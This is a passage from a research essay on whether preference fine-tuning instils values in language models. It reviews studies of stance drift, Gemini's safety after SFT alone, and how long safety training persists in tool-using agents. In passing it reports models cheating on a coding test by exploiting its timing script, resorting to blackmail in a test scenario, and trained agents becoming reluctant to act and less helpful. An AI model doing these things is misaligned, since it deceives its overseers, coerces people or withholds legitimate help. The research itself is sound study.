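PPO moved the Alpaca-trained model a long way towards opposition, and on economic policy it moved it by 0.54. It therefore doesn't always preserve the stances from SFT. (Bhatia and colleagues list identical drifts for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models, presumably by mistake, so it's unclear which of the two these figures describe.)

They also argue that DPO strengthens stances the model already favours and only partly instils others. This holds for some topics, but on abortion DPO raised the WildChat model's opposition by 0.90, so nearly all its answers must have changed to opposition. On the topic "racism", training towards support instead lowered measured support by 0.07, and training towards opposition raised it by 0.18. It is unclear what supporting "racism" as a topic means, and the classifier or the model that wrote the answers may have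 interpreted it inconsistently.

Some of the difference between methods may also come from how much each method's settings let the model change. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and they found larger drifts when they weakened it. But DPO has a KL penalty too, and its β in these runs was 0.1, compared with 0.05 for PPO. DPO's learning rate was also 20 times as high as PPO's and SimPO's.

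PPO also depends on answers the model writes itself, so it can't reward a stance the model never expresses. The same limit may have applied to GRPO, which also relies on the model's own answers, when Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on survey answers typical of each US political party. They used SFT to teach it Republican answers, then DPO to teach it Democratic ones, and finished with GRPO. The model ended up with the same party preference whether the GRPO data were entirely Republican or at least 80% Democratic.

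### Gemini's safety behaviour after SFT alone

These are all small models tuned on public datasets. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports a related result for much larger commercial models. The researchers tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data alone, then compared them with the released models, which had gone through further stages such as reinforcement learning.

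The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- how often the model made the wrong choice in short alignment dilemmas
- how often it answered harmful requests, and how often it refused harmless ones that only looked harmful
- how often it cheated on a programming task by exploiting the way a script timed its solution
- how it responded to 50,000 real prompts from users of Google's AI Studio

The SFT-only models and the released models behaved very similarly across these tests, which the researchers had not expected. They conclude that most of Gemini's safety-related properties come from pretraining and SFT together, but they warn against applying the result to other model families and say it may change in future versions of Gemini.

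The comparison has no pretrained-only model, as one reader pointed out in the comments, so it can't separate what SFT contributed from what was already there after pretraining. Another reader suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak. If so, the result would reflect one company's training in 2026 and would be little evidence of what preference fine-tuning can achieve. The tests may also miss behaviours that the later stages changed.

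### Safety training that survived later training

Preference training can have a large and lasting effect on safety when the paired responses differ enough. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied models that use tools. In one task, a user asks the model to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't say by how much. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and changed the patient's record. Afterwards, it asked the user to confirm the dose.

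The 144 tasks come from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which one language model simulates the tools and another gives the agent separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Plaut collected attempts at the tasks from 27 models and formed DPO pairs from attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points. He trained four open models on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. He used different models to score the training data and the test, so learning the training scorer's quirks wouldn't raise test scores.

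Some models had safety training followed by helpfulness training. Plaut measured how much of the safety gain remained as

persistence = [safety(S then H) − safety(H)] / [safety(S) − safety(H)],

where S is safety training and H is helpfulness training. A value of 1 means that helpfulness training undid none of the gain, and 0 means that it undid all of it. The average was 0.84. In the opposite order, almost none of the helpfulness gain survived safety training, with averages of 0.11 and 0.04 at the two settings of β.

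This differs from the Gemini result because a preference method produced most of the safe behaviour, in models that had already gone through their developers' post-training. The two results are still compatible, because Plaut's pairs were designed to differ widely in safety, much as the synthetic pairs in *Value Drifts* differed widely in stance, and we can't tell from the Gemini comparison what the later stages of training rewarded.

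High persistence could also mean that the helpfulness training was ineffective, since a second stage that did nothing would leave the whole gain in place. Plaut doubts this explanation but hasn't ruled it out. He also notes that he used only DPO, one benchmark and fairly small models. Earlier research on chat models found that a few adversarial examples were enough to remove their safety training.

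Some of the safety gain may be a general reluctance to act. Across all the training runs, models that became safer became less helpful, and a straight-line relationship accounted for 77% of the variation. An agent that refuses everything typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. In the best attempts in the training data, the agent looked up the missing information and then completed the task safely. None of the trained models learned to do this reliably, even when Plaut rewarded safety and helpfulness together.

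### The stage that teaches a value may not be its source

Preference training may have contributed to a stance even if the model acquired it during SFT. WildChat's answers, like UltraChat's, came from an OpenAI model already tuned on human preferences, in this case GPT-3.5. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the neutrality in WildChat reflects GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse. If so, in an experiment that tracks only the small Llama model, a norm that GPT-3.5 learned from preference training may appear to come from SFT alone.

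Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026), a follow-up on Gemini, shows that such a transfer can happen. Researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts several times, changing only which model had written the answers. They measured two odd traits of Gemini models: doubting that the current year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in an artificial test scenario. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not with the dataset's original answers, which came from two other companies' models.

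About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Deleting these prompts had almost no effect on the model's confusion about dates, but the confusion disappeared when the researchers replaced Gemini's answers to only these prompts with the original ones. A third trait, the model's tendency to express distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, depended more on the prompts than on which model wrote the answers. The researchers add that if a teacher model acquires a behaviour through reinforcement learning, SFT can pass it on to later models.

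Pretraining can also influence what the preference stage rewards. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ systematically in their values, even after training on identical preference data. Some of the reward may therefore reflect the base model instead of the people who labeled the data. *Alignment Pretraining* found effects that lasted through post-training but became weaker, and OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that this research had not tested whether they survive the much heavier post-training of the most advanced models.

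### What a claim of instilled values needs

A researcher who claims that preference fine-tuning gave a model a value needs to measure that value separately from quality. Stances, refusal rates and honesty tests can do this, but win rates and average rewards can't. Even then, a measured stance can change because fine-tuning made the model's most likely answers even more likely, or because the model refuses less often. The researcher should therefore also sample the untuned model at a lower temperature and report refusals separately from balanced answers.

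The starting model should also fit its own data well. If 72% of the SFT examples are neutral but the SFT model is neutral only 60% of the time, preference training that raises the neutral share to 72% may only have finished fitting the model to the SFT data. This fit is easier to check for stances than for whole answers, because there are only three stance categories and the check doesn't require training a discriminator.

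Suppose the shares of support, neutral and opposition are 20%, 72% and 8% in the SFT data, 30%, 60% and 10% in the SFT model, and 60%, 30% and 10% after preference training. With the tuned model's shares as the target t, the total movement in stance is 0.21 nats. The repair term is −0.21 and the preference component is 0.42. A model that fitted the SFT data perfectly would have started twice as far from the target, so the movement here can't be repair. Bhatia and colleagues could do this calculation because they measured stances in both the data and the models. However, they estimated the data's stances from a retrieved sample whose questions differ from the test questions.

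The two answers in a training pair should differ in the value being taught and in as little else as possible. Otherwise a model may learn fluency or length along with the value. The safe and unsafe answers in BSO carry the same risk. The synthetic pairs in *Value Drifts* come close to this standard, because one model wrote both answers to each prompt under nearly identical instructions. Ordinary pairs can mislead a reward model even when the annotators had good reasons for their choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated superficial features of answers and found that they had a correlation of 0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with people's choices.

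Finally, the value should appear in situations unlike those used in training. Plaut's four starting models had all received safety training from their developers, but before he trained them further, one of his two scorers rated their safety on the tool-using tasks at only 1.4 to 1.7 out of 3. What they had learned about refusing harmful requests in a chat didn't make them careful with a patient's medication. Plaut's training carried over to tasks the models hadn't seen, but these came from the same benchmark. Bhatia and colleagues also trained and tested their models on the same 11 topics. They could extend the test by asking a model trained to oppose immigration to summarise a news story about refugees or help an employer choose between job applicants.

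New situations can also reveal a value that nobody intended to teach. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34% less often, although three-quarters of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. A model trained on these preferences might learn to stay on topic, or it might learn to avoid environmental concerns altogether. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask it questions where sustainability is relevant.
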